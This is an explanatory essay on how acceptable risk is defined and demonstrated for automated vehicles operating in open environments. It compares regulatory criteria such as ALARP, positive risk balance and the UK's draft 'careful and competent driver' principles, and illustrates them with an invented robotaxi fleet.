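# Defining and arguing "safe enough" for systems whose environments cannot be fully modelled

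## What "safe enough" asks, and why an open environment makes it hard

Safety engineering aims to keep the harm that machines cause within acceptable bounds. Its older methods suit a machine in a factory or a power station, where designers can describe in fair detail what will happen around it. A driverless car works in an open environment, which changes over time and presents situations that nobody can fully list in advance. Drones, medical software and general-purpose AI models pose similar difficulties.

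Nobody can promise that such a system will never hurt anyone. Very timid driving would lower the risk, but Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, point out that it would also sacrifice the mobility people want from a car, so developers can reduce the risk but never remove it. The question is then whether the car is safe enough, which depends on whether anyone can define how much risk is acceptable and whether anyone can show, with a sound argument, that a given system meets that definition.

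An invented case illustrates both questions. A company wants to run 1,000 driverless taxis in a city where it has never operated. Each car will drive 50,000 miles a year, or about 137 a day, for a fleet total of 50 million miles a year. The scale is realistic. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) put the fleet of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, at roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026. *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) reports that Waymo adds 50 million driverless miles every quarter, which is also about 50,000 miles per car per year.

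### Basic terms

A *hazard* is a condition of the system or its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as worn brakes or a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. *Harm* includes injury to people and damage to property or the environment, following the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) guide for writers of safety standards. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a fleet that scrapes a bumper every week may pose less risk than one that kills someone every five years.

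Nolte and colleagues trace the probability to three factors: how often hazardous behaviour occurs, how long the system operates where that behaviour can hurt someone, and how often someone or something averts the harm at the last moment. As a made-up example, suppose a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars ahead of one of the taxis once every 10,000 miles, so that the fleet meets 5,000 such pedestrians a year. If the taxi is going too fast one time in a hundred, 50 of them are in danger. If hard braking or a quick step back saves nine in ten of those, the taxis hit five people a year. The company's engineers control only part of this result, because how often people step out and how quickly they jump back depend on the city.

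*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the engineers have taken all their protective measures. An *acceptance criterion* is the stated condition, numerical or qualitative, that residual risk must meet before anyone may use the system. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) collects the car industry's working definitions. Under ISO 26262, the standard for failures in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, safety means the absence of unreasonable risk, and a risk is unreasonable if people judge it unacceptable in its context by "valid societal moral concepts". UN News (2026) reported that new UN rules also require manufacturers to demonstrate that an automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk.

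The *operating limits* of a system, which engineers call its "operational design domain", are the places, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers designed it for. A *scenario* is a sequence of events that engineers describe for analysis or testing. For example, a child steps out from behind a parked car while the taxi is doing 25 miles an hour on a wet road. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

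Those last four words cause most of the difficulty, and Koopman and Widen would remove them. They argue that nobody may assume the environment is fully known or will stay the same. A pilot can decline to take off in a storm, but a driverless taxi has nobody on board to make that decision. Its makers must therefore also ensure that it recognises when conditions exceed its limits and responds in an acceptably safe way.

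### The classical procedure

The US Department of Defense's military standard MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012), sets out the traditional method in eight elements, from documenting the approach to managing risk for the rest of the system's life. The method's technical core has four steps: describe the environment, list the hazards, derive requirements, and verify them. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the Technical University of Braunschweig, works through a hypothetical case that shows how much depends on the description of the environment. An automated car approaches a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them.

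Describing the environment means writing down the operating limits and what the car will meet inside them. Here the engineers include straight inner-city roads with one lane in each direction, parking lanes, pedestrians, and stationary vehicles of various types. Suppose they leave out the areas that parked vehicles hide from view.

To list the hazards, analysts examine the hardware, the software, the intended use and the operational environment, drawing on accident records and experience of similar systems. They then rate each hazard's severity and probability. The Department of Defense uses four severity categories and six probability levels, and a table gives the risk level, from low to high, for each combination. A mishap that could kill someone never ranks below "medium" unless the engineers eliminate the hazard. The probability depends on exposure as well as on the machine. An event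 that happens once in 50 million miles would reach any single taxi in the invented fleet about once in 1,000 years, and the fleet as a whole about once a year. Analysts therefore need a model of the surroundings both to identify an event and to estimate how often it will happen.

Requirements depend on the surroundings even more directly. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) defines a requirement as a condition on the world outside the machine, whereas a specification gives the builder enough to make the machine without knowing anything more about that world. Pamela Zave, who developed these ideas with Jackson, holds that the environment is "the only thing" that matters for requirements. For example, a taxi might be required not to hit a pedestrian who steps out 12 metres ahead, and the builder's specification might be a limit of 20 miles an hour beside parked cars. At that speed,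 a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 10 metres. On a wet surface that allows half the deceleration, it needs about 16. Whether the specification satisfies the requirement therefore depends on an assumption about the road's grip.

Protective measures also depend on who is present. The Department of Defense ranks them by effectiveness, with designs that remove the hazard first, warning devices near the bottom, and procedures and training last. A driverless taxi has no driver to warn or train, so the two lowest-ranked kinds of measure can't rely on one.

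Verification is the check, by analysis, test, demonstration or inspection, that the system meets its requirements. In the hidden pedestrian case, the car can pass every check and still hit someone, because the tests are derived from the requirements, the requirements from the list of hazards, and the list from a description that omitted hidden areas. Unless a test happens to reproduce the situation, the omission will still be there when the car is on the road.

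### Four gaps in a model of the surroundings

An engineer may know that a situation occurs without knowing how often. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, borrow the economist Frank Knight's distinction between decisions where the probabilities are known and decisions where only the possible outcomes are known. Safety work tries to turn the second kind into the first. In the made-up figures above, if people in the new city step out between parked cars twice as often as people did where the company gathered its data, the taxis hit ten pedestrians a year instead of five, with no change to the cars. The company can at least measure this frequency by sending out cars with human drivers and recording how often people step out.

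Counting helps less with kinds of situation that nobody has listed. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that followed a long bus with a joint in the middle, tracked the front half, ignored the back half and drove into it. Other vehicles dragged downed power lines along a street or got stuck in wet concrete. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise although no part has failed, directs engineers to search for unknown dangerous scenarios until the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable. This presupposes that they can reach that point before release. Koopman and Widen doubt that they can when hazards have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a very large number of individual hazards each occur very rarely. If there were 10,000 different oddities, each occurring once in 500 million miles, the invented fleet would meet any particular one about once in ten years. It would still meet some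 oddity 1,000 times a year, and fixing each after its first appearance would barely change the total.

A description that was complete on the day of release can also go out of date. Burton and Herd say assumptions can become invalid in three ways: the surroundings change, the owners use the system for a different task, or experience in the field reveals conditions that were there all along. A city might reroute a bus lane, or a new kind of scooter might appear. Rain can change the surroundings within an hour, as in the robotaxi flood incidents of 2026. Collecting more data from before the change does not help, and may do harm by making the company confident in the wrong numbers.

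The remaining gap arises because people respond to the system. If pedestrians learn that the taxis always stop, more of them may step out, and the frequency of stepping out that the company measured before launch will no longer hold. The San Francisco Fire Department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, and Koopman and Widen observe that crews had to give the cars attention they needed for the emergency. They also note that robotaxis exactly as safe as human drivers could still increase deaths by drawing passengers off buses and trains, because travelling by car is far more dangerous than mass transit. Studying a single car would not reveal this effect. Most evidence of such reactions comes from use, when the people concerned already bear the risk.

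### How much of this comes from machine learning

Many engineers attribute the difficulty to machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Koopman's slogan is that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the traditional diagram that pairs each stage of design with a stage of testing. Nolte and colleagues think machine learning explains only part of the difficulty.

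Nolte and colleagues build on a model by Burton and Herd, who identify three sources of uncertainty. First, the environment is complex, unpredictable and perhaps impossible to model completely. Second, the system observes it through sensors with limited range, resolution and field of view. Third, the system draws conclusions from these partial observations using algorithms that may be hard to predict. All three add to a further uncertainty about whether the safety argument is right. Nolte and colleagues restate this further uncertainty as residual risk, and conclude that engineers can never reduce it to zero because the open world will always contribute some.

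If every learned component in the taxi were replaced with hand-written rules, the parked van would still block the view, and the engineers would still have forgotten about hidden areas. In the paper's case study, the main remedy is the same for both kinds of software: include hidden areas in the description of the world, and require the car to respond to people who may be in them. Machine learning adds one requirement, that the training data contain labelled examples of such areas.

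The argument is sound, but it rests on one hypothetical case, chosen because the fault lies in the description, so it does not show what share of real failures begin with a faulty description. Nolte and colleagues also grant that learned models bring their own risks. Engineers cannot inspect a network with up to trillions of parameters as they would a conventional design, and a slight change of input can produce a large change of output. These weaknesses also make the openness of the world harder to deal with. Koopman and Widen warn that if the training data contain too few people in yellow clothing, the software may not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person, and it may have no means of detecting that it has met something unfamiliar. The main claim still stands, because even a company that understood its neural networks completely would not know from that what is in the streets.

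### The two questions, separated

Burton and Herd write the condition for an "acceptably safe" learned component as an inequality. Simplified, it is

P(G | A) ≥ AC

where A stands for the assumptions about the operating limits and the rest of the system, G for the guarantees that the component must meet (locating hazardous objects to within 20 centimetres, for instance), and AC for the acceptance criterion, expressed as a minimum probability of success. The left-hand side is the probability that the component meets its guarantees when the assumptions hold, with each situation weighted by how often it occurs in the real environment.

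No amount of testing will settle whether anyone can define acceptable risk, the limit that a system's risk must stay within. The Department of Defense defines it as whatever risk the appropriate authority is willing to accept. ISO's guide appeals instead to the current values of society, but *Managing Inherent Risk* (Braun, Brettin and colleagues, 2026) notes that such values are far from a criterion an engineer can apply. There are several candidate measures, but an open environment restricts the choice. Engineers who cannot foresee every dangerous event cannot set a separate limit for each one, so they need a criterion for the aggregated risk of the whole fleet over time. Such a criterion can miss serious problems because, as Braun and colleagues acknowledge, a system can improve the overall balance of risk and still behave unacceptably under specific conditions.

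Whether anyone can show that a system meets the criterion is a factual question about the left-hand side, but nobody can simply look up the answer. Burton and Herd hold that nobody can ever perfectly characterise the distribution of situations for a task like driving. Testers work with a sample, and the simple estimate of the failure rate gives every item in it equal weight, even though the situations will not be equally common in the city. They call the difference between the estimated and actual failure rates the assurance gap. Statistics can narrow this gap, but the rest has to be covered by an argument that the assumptions behind the statistics are appropriate, which is open to dispute in a way that a count of failures is not.

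A safety standard and the evidence for meeting it can each exist without the other. The city could require the 1,000 taxis to injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but the company might be unable to show that they meet this standard until they had driven a great many miles. Or the company could have records of 100 million miles driven elsewhere when nobody has decided what the company must prove with them.

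## Choosing a measure of acceptable risk

Researchers have looked for a measure of acceptable risk by studying how the public behaves and by asking people what they want. Regulators and engineers have mostly set their own limits or compared a new system with an old one.

### What people put up with and what they accept

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring acceptable risk from accident records. He held that society balances a technology's benefits against its harms by trial and error, so the death rates of established activities should show where that balance lies. Otway and Cohen (1975) summarise his findings in *Revealed Preferences*. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, acceptable risk rose with about the cube of the benefit, and the death rate from disease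 seemed to act as a yardstick for other risks.

If these results held, a regulator could estimate the benefit of a taxi service in dollars and read off the permissible number of deaths. Otway and Cohen reworked the same data and got different curves. The cubic relationship came partly from miners' wages, which rose with the accident rate. But miners also earn money for digging coal, and once Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for that, the relationship became nearly linear. Among voluntary activities, risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8. The involuntary group had only four data points, and one of them, natural hazards, was placed arbitrarily because nobody had assigned it a benefit. The other three fitted a sixth power. The two new curves crossed, so they did not differ by a constant factor of 1,000.

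Otway and Cohen still think that people care whether they can control or avoid a risk. This matters for the taxis because the same fleet puts at risk both passengers, who chose to ride, and pedestrians, who made no such choice.

Accident records also don't show whether people accept a risk or merely put up with it. In 1978 psychologists in Oregon asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The members generally thought current risks were too high, and their ratings showed little systematic relationship between existing risks and benefits. Only the risk levels they said they would accept rose with benefit. Members of one organisation don't represent the whole public, and respondents can say a risk should be lower without giving anything up. But the result undermines the 1969 method's assumption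 that the risks a society has are the ones it wants.

### Absolute limits

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, limits an individual's yearly risk of death. It regards a risk above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for a worker, and a risk above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public if someone else imposes it on them. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A risk in between is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. These limits stop anyone from justifying a very high risk to a factory's neighbours by pointing to the benefit for everyone else.

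Road traffic fits these limits badly. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, in a population of about 340 million, so the average risk is around 1 in 8,500, which is above HSE's limit for the public. A single taxi fleet, however, passes too easily. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives the US rate for 2022 as one death per 74 million miles, or 0.68 deaths a year over the invented fleet's 50 million miles. In a city of a million residents, the average resident's annual risk from the fleet would be 0.68 in a million, which HSE would call broadly acceptable. The taxis could pass while being no safer than human drivers, because they supply a small share of the city's traffic. The company would have to look separately at people with unusual exposure, such as road workers who spend all day beside the cars.

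Aircraft designers limit the probability of each dangerous failure separately. European and American regulators expect any single failure condition that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. They derived this figure from the historical rate of serious accidents, which was about one per million flight hours. Failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of those accidents, so regulators allowed all such failures together 10⁻⁷ per hour. They assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 such failure conditions and allotted each one a hundredth of the total.

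The division works only if designers know roughly how many items share the budget. At an average of 25 miles an hour, the taxis spend 2 million hours a year on the road. If there were 100 ways for a taxi to kill someone, each at the aviation limit, the fleet would kill one person every five years. If there were 10,000, as in a heavy-tailed environment, it would kill 20 people a year even though each hazard met the limit.

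The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles. A footnote suggests an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation from all causes combined, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. The amendments in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) mainly concern automated valet parking and leave the footnote unchanged.

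At 25 miles an hour, the European figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, or 0.2 a year for the invented fleet. The US rate was 1.35 per 100 million miles in 2022. The federal estimate for 2024 is 1.20, which would mean 0.6 deaths a year over the fleet's mileage. The European figure is about a third of the estimated 2024 US rate.

That ratio depends on speed, since a shuttle averaging 10 miles an hour could kill one person per 100 million miles and still meet the hourly figure. It also depends on what counts as an hour of operation, which is not in the regulation's list of definitions. Each taxi needs about five and a half hours to drive its 137 miles a day. If the company also counted time spent waiting for passengers with the system switched on, for a total of 16 hours a day, the criterion would allow 0.58 deaths a year, and the taxis could be about as deadly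 per mile as human drivers.

### Weighing costs and comparing systems

British law goes beyond fixed limits by requiring operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This test comes from a 1949 court case about a death in a coal mine.

Suppose better side sensors would cost the company $2,000 per taxi per year, or $2 million for the fleet, and would prevent one death every 20 years. If the regulator values preventing a death at $10 million, the yearly benefit is $500,000, so the sensors cost four times what they are worth. HSE has set no fixed multiple, so whether four times is *grossly* disproportionate is a matter of judgement. The answer also depends on the engineers' assumptions about the city. If people step out from between parked cars twice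 as often as assumed, and the sensors prevent twice as many deaths, the ratio falls to two.

ALARP has the advantage that a company can't stop at a target when a cheap improvement is available. But on its own it sets no upper limit on risk, because a dangerous machine might have no affordable remedy. HSE sets that limit with its intolerable band.

Under the French railway rule *globalement au moins aussi bon*, a new system must be, taken as a whole, at least as good as the equivalent system already in use. The rule keeps overall safety from declining without requiring a price on safety or a theory of how much risk is acceptable, but somebody has to decide what counts as equivalent. Human-driven taxis are the natural comparison for robotaxis, but if most passengers would otherwise have taken the bus, the comparison could instead be with buses, which are safer and so set a stricter standard.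 Because the rule applies to the system as a whole, designers can also offset extra danger in one place with less danger in another.

German engineers developed a third rule, minimum endogenous mortality. It starts from the age group least likely to die of natural causes, children between about 5 and 15, with an assumed death rate of 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technical system may add no more than a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 per person per year, because someone may be exposed to as many as 20 such systems and many small risks could add up to a large one. The rule is far too lax for the invented fleet, since it would allow ten deaths a year in a city of a million people. Human drivers would cause about a fifteenth as many over the same 50 million miles.

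### Safer than a human driver

For cars, the system already in use is the human driver. A *positive risk balance* means that automated vehicles cause less harm overall than the human driving they replace. Koopman and Widen credit the idea largely to a German government ethics commission that reported in 2017. Under the commission's second rule, licensing automated systems is justified only if they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Its third rule allows residual risk that technology cannot avoid, as long as the balance is positive.

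The EU rule is slightly weaker than the German one. The European Commission defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A car exactly as safe as one driven by a human would therefore meet the EU rule but not the German one.

The comparison is easy to explain and starts from a risk people already live with, but it is hard to decide which human drivers to use. Koopman and Widen imagine a new automated car with the latest safety equipment, driving in fair weather on empty city streets. Its makers compare it with the average human, who drives a 12-year-old car in snow, in twilight and on dangerous secondary roads, and is sometimes drunk. The choice of drivers can change the result several-fold. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type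 of road is about five times that on the safest. If human drivers in the taxis' own city caused only 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet that just met the European figure would bring no improvement.

Some of these choices are matters of policy. A regulator could leave drunk drivers out of the comparison, arguing that a machine should be at least as safe as a sober person. The European Commission also wants manufacturers to consider "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles" where data exist, which is the central standard in UK law and UN rules.

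Even a fair comparison between fleets can hide the computer driver's effect on safety. Koopman and Widen describe automated cars with a death rate 10% below that of human-driven cars, where automatic emergency braking accounts for the entire improvement. These cars are *more* dangerous with the computer driving than with a person driving, but the braking system prevents more deaths than the computer driver adds. They call this a risk subsidy. They cite Goodall's estimate that early users of a driving automation feature crashed 11% more often with it on than with it off, although even with it on, they crashed much less often than the average American vehicle. That feature needed constant human supervision, so the estimate doesn't apply to driverless taxis, but it shows why the company should compare its taxis with human drivers in equally well-equipped cars.

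The next question is how much safer than a human driver the car should be. In 2017 Kalra and Groves, researchers at the American think tank RAND, popularised the view that 10% is enough. The public may want much more. In a survey published in *Risk Analysis*, Liu, Yang and Xu divided 499 people into groups that judged either self-driving or human-driven vehicles. Participants said whether they would accept various frequencies of traffic death, and the researchers compared the frequencies that the same share of each group accepted. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable, and had to cut the risk to about a hundredth of its current level to be broadly acceptable.

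The table applies these answers to the invented fleet, taking the 2022 US rate as the human benchmark.

| Measure | Deaths per 100 million miles | Expected deaths per year | One death about every |
|---|---|---|---|
| US human rate, 2022 | 1.35 | 0.68 | 18 months |
| 10% safer | 1.22 | 0.61 | 20 months |
| European indicative figure, at 25 mph | 0.40 | 0.20 | 5 years |
| Five times as safe | 0.27 | 0.14 | 7 years |
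| 100 times as safe | 0.014 | 0.007 | 150 years |

The survey supports the claim that people hold machines to a higher standard more strongly than it supports a specific factor, such as five or 100. Participants were judging frequencies on paper, and few people have a feeling for the difference between one death in 100 million miles and one in 500 million. Robotaxi ridership shows only what passengers accept, though companies might cite it as evidence of the public's real preference.

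### What one net figure hides

Koopman and Widen regard a positive risk balance as necessary but not sufficient. In one of their hypothetical cases, total deaths fall by half, but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. In a less extreme case from Koopman's *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, robotaxi passengers face no risk of death, but pedestrians die three times as often as today. Pedestrian deaths would rise from 7,522, the 2022 figure, to about 22,600, yet total road deaths would still fall by more than 40%.

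The same thing could happen on a small scale with the invented fleet. Pedestrians make up about 19% of American road deaths, so human drivers would kill 0.13 pedestrians a year over the fleet's 50 million miles. If the taxis met the European figure of 0.2 deaths a year and all the victims were pedestrians, pedestrian deaths would rise by more than half even though total deaths would fall by 70%.

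A manufacturer can also use a net figure to excuse conduct that nobody would excuse in a person. If an automated car runs a red light and kills someone on the crossing, its maker might point out that the fleet has halved the death rate. Koopman and Widen write that a human who saves 1,000 lives gets no "coupon for one free homicide", because courts judge guilt on the facts of the particular case. Koopman and Widen would hold the computer driver to the same standard and make the manufacturer responsible.

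Makers sometimes make the opposite mistake and leave out crashes that were legally someone else's fault. Koopman and Widen imagine robotaxis that brake for no visible reason and are rear-ended twice as often as human-driven cars. The driver behind is blamed every time, so none of these crashes would count against the taxis. The two propose requiring robotaxis to beat human drivers both on crashes where the taxi is at fault and on all crashes together.

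Averages also hide harm that comes all at once, since a fleet with a good yearly average could have most of its crashes in a single night. Human drivers make different mistakes, but a faulty software update reaches the whole fleet. A power cut that disables traffic lights could also disrupt every driverless taxi in the city on the same evening.

### Several criteria at once

Koopman and Widen conclude that an automated vehicle should meet all of the following criteria:

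- It causes no more harm than human drivers do in comparable conditions and with comparable safety equipment.
- It moves no net risk onto vulnerable or disadvantaged groups.
- It almost never drives in a way that would be negligent in a human, and it drives defensively around other people's mistakes.
- Its makers follow the industry's own safety standards.
- Each of its behaviours is free of unreasonable risk, or carries a risk as low as reasonably practicable.
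- Its makers deal with ethical concerns such as openness and accountability, and do not use test drivers or customers as scapegoats for defective technology.

Koopman has since added a criterion for the transport system as a whole, under which automated vehicles should not raise deaths per head of population, whether by adding traffic or by drawing passengers away from buses.

Following the economist Herbert Simon, Koopman treats each criterion as a threshold. A design must meet every threshold but need not be perfect, and doing well on one criterion can't make up for failing another. Combining the criteria into a weighted score instead would require someone to decide how many passengers' deaths count as much as one pedestrian's, and how many blocked fire engines are acceptable for each life saved.

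He also shows why no single criterion can replace the others. Suppose every car in a city drove like an average 18-year-old. The roads might become much more dangerous, but there might be no particular defect for a regulator to order the makers to fix. American regulators look for unreasonable risk mainly in specific features, so they could miss a problem that a comparison of crash rates would reveal.

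But the criteria can conflict. A taxi that stops in its lane when it is confused may protect its passengers while blocking an ambulance. The conflict is starker under Koopman and Widen's provisional rule for unavoidable crashes, which forbids a car from swerving into anyone who was not already in danger. A car heading for a tree must hit it, even if this kills several passengers and swerving would have killed one pedestrian. Koopman and Widen concede that the rule is probably not optimal on some utilitarian views, but defend it as clear and consistent with the German commission's guidance.

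The criterion about vulnerable groups needs more work than the others. The more groups an analyst examines, the more likely it is that at least one will appear worse off by chance. With 20 independent groups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the taxis have made nobody less safe. Koopman asks for no "substantive" increase in risk to an identifiable group, which leaves some room for judgement. A regulator would still have to name the groups and the permitted margin before looking at the data.

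The main argument for releasing automated cars as soon as they are slightly better than human drivers is that every extra criterion may delay a vehicle that would save lives. If automated cars that were 10% safer replaced every car in the United States, they would prevent about 4,000 deaths a year, but nobody can replace every car at once. For the invented fleet, a 10% improvement prevents 0.07 deaths a year, or one every 15 years, so delaying release by a year to fix a danger to pedestrians would forgo very little benefit. The number of lives lost to delay grows with the size of the fleet, so it makes sense to settle the criteria while fleets are small.

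Advocates of early release can reply that makers learn from the first cars how to build better ones, so delaying release also postpones the large benefit that comes later. This is a stronger argument, but it depends on how much a company learns from carrying passengers without a safety driver that it could not have learned with one. Some would even accept cars that are worse than human drivers for a while, for the same reason. Koopman and Widen object that this shifts risk from future road users onto present ones, in return for an improvement that may arrive late or never.

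### Who bears the risk and who decides

Passengers choose the ride and benefit from it, and the company collects the fare. Pedestrians, cyclists and ambulance crews share the risk without having agreed to it. EU law gives them some protection, since the European Commission forbids designers to put the lives of people inside the vehicle ahead of the lives of those outside.

The people who bear the risk rarely set the criterion. In the EU, the manufacturer defines it, and an approval authority then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles to federal standards, and the regulator mostly acts after a specific defect shows up on the road. Koopman and Widen ask whether higher levels of government should be able to stop a city from banning test vehicles near its schools.

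Koopman wants everyone with a stake to have a say in the thresholds, but he gives no procedure for settling disagreements, and some will be hard to settle. One reader of his essay objected to the criterion about the transport system. The reader argued that if robotaxis let people make journeys they could not make before, someone must weigh those journeys against the additional deaths, and this is partly "a judgment about what makes life worth living". A frail person who can finally visit friends and a parent whose child walks to school may judge this differently, and neither has a special claim to decide for the other.

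## Setting a legal standard without a number

British law and the new UN regulation on automated driving require an automated vehicle to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. They also require evidence about how the vehicle drives and how its maker manages safety. Neither sets an overall figure for acceptable risk, even an indicative one like the European Commission's.

Under the British Road Traffic Act 1988, people drive carelessly if their driving falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver, and dangerously if it falls far below. Courts apply this test to one piece of driving at a time, after the event, so they don't have to decide how often a careful driver crashes.

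### The British principles

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the Secretary of State for Transport authorise vehicles to drive themselves on roads in Great Britain. A vehicle qualifies if its makers intend one of its features to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. To judge whether it is safe, the minister must consult a statement of safety principles, which has two aims under the Act. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them, which is a positive risk balance for the whole road network.

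The Act grew out of a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform. They put forward three possible standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

A standard based on fault would overlook crashes that a robotaxi provokes, and one based on the average driver would include drunk and distracted drivers. Everyone who responded to the commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest. The commissions left the decision to ministers. When the government of the day proposed "competent and careful" as the standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

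The current government published its draft statement on 17 June 2026 in a consultation paper, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). In shortened form, its ten principles are that self-driving vehicles should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards early
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
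6. improve road safety for all, with no disproportionate increase in risk to any group
7. interact safely with other road users, especially the most vulnerable
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. suit the territory where they will operate

An examiner could watch for most of these from the passenger seat or on a test track, but not the sixth, because improving road safety for all is an effect of the whole fleet over years. Its wording is also weaker than the government's explanation of it. Officials write that the overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group, but the wording bans only *disproportionate* increases, which seems to permit some increase.

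The tenth principle sets rules for using statistics but no numerical target. If a company compares its vehicles with human drivers, the human data should come from similar places and circumstances and represent sober, attentive, law-abiding British drivers.

British and Dutch officials have begun to turn the standard into an assessment. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with the national vehicle approval authority to adapt the examiners' framework to automated vehicles, initially for commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch approval authority, which is considering how to assess automated lane-keeping systems, defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This definition is more exact than anything in the British draft because it identifies a group of people whose driving could be observed.

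### Why the government refused a number

A respondent and a member of the public separately suggested that the government set a numerical standard, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, or performance equal to that of the safest few per cent of drivers. The Department for Transport rejected the idea for several reasons.

One reason for not setting a number is the lack of data. Britain has no large self-driving fleet, and officials expect early deployments to be too small to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term. A pilot of 20 taxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover a million miles a year. At the 2022 US rate, human drivers covering the same distance each year would cause about one death every 74 years, so a year without a death would be almost no evidence of how safe the taxis are.

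Officials also doubt the benchmark because crash rates vary between types of road, data for any one locality may be sparse, and official statistics may miss some collisions. Some police forces have had problems collecting data. These problems hardly affect the national trend, but they make local comparisons unreliable, and a service that starts in one city needs a local comparison.

The remaining objection concerns timing. Collision figures arrive after the vehicles are on the road, and the minister has to decide before.

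The shortage of data and the delay are good reasons not to make a crash rate the test for authorisation, but weaker reasons not to state one as an aim. In January 2026 the same government set a target of cutting deaths and serious injuries on British roads by 65% by 2035, which it can't check until the figures come in. It could likewise say what injury rate it expects of self-driving vehicles, authorise them on other evidence, and check the rate later. The doubts about the benchmark are more serious, but they also apply to a comparison with careful and competent drivers. If officials can't establish how often ordinary drivers crash in a particular town, it will be even harder to establish how often careful ones do.

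### What respondents and the public thought

The government asked for evidence before drafting the principles. A companion paper with the same short title, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), summarises the 80 responses. Organisations sent 65 of them, including eleven from safety and road user groups, nine from insurers and seven from vehicle developers or manufacturers, but none from a disability group. A principle on equality and fairness had the broadest support, with 85% of those who answered the question in favour. On the government's account of how officials would use the principles before deployment, 45% agreed, 23% disagreed and the rest were neutral.

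Some respondents thought the standard was too low because it would allow as many deaths as there are now, is undemanding for machines that never tire, and may not satisfy a public that judges machines more severely than people. Others thought it was realistic and feared that a higher standard would raise costs and delay the benefits. A few argued that nobody could define the standard, since case law contains no absolute standard of careless or dangerous driving.

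Members of the public had similar doubts about the phrase "careful and competent". The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with 84 participants and separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. Before the workshops, 38% thought the phrase a reasonable benchmark, and afterwards 73% did. Most of the change came from people who had been unsure.

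The workshops were not a representative poll, and the organisers had shown participants a graph that placed careful and competent driving well above the average, which is not clear from the phrase itself. People accepted the benchmark only once they understood this, and even then they disagreed about how far above average. One participant thought half of all drivers were careful and competent, while others wanted the standard to match the top 5%. One called the phrase "quite woolly". The researchers recommended criteria that would equate it with "the very best drivers", whereas the government's paper says only that it is higher than average.

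In *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, DG Cities, one of the consultancies behind the workshops, reports a survey suggesting that the level of safety matters to potential passengers. It found that 37% of respondents would use a vehicle as safe as a competent and careful driver, 57% would use a slightly safer one, and about three in four would use a much safer one. These are stated intentions, and people may behave differently when a cheap taxi is available.

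### Since the consultation closed

The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026, and the government does not appear to have published its response by early December. ITS UK, an association of transport technology companies, called the draft a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), but asked for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. Parliament must approve the final statement, and the government expects the wider legal framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

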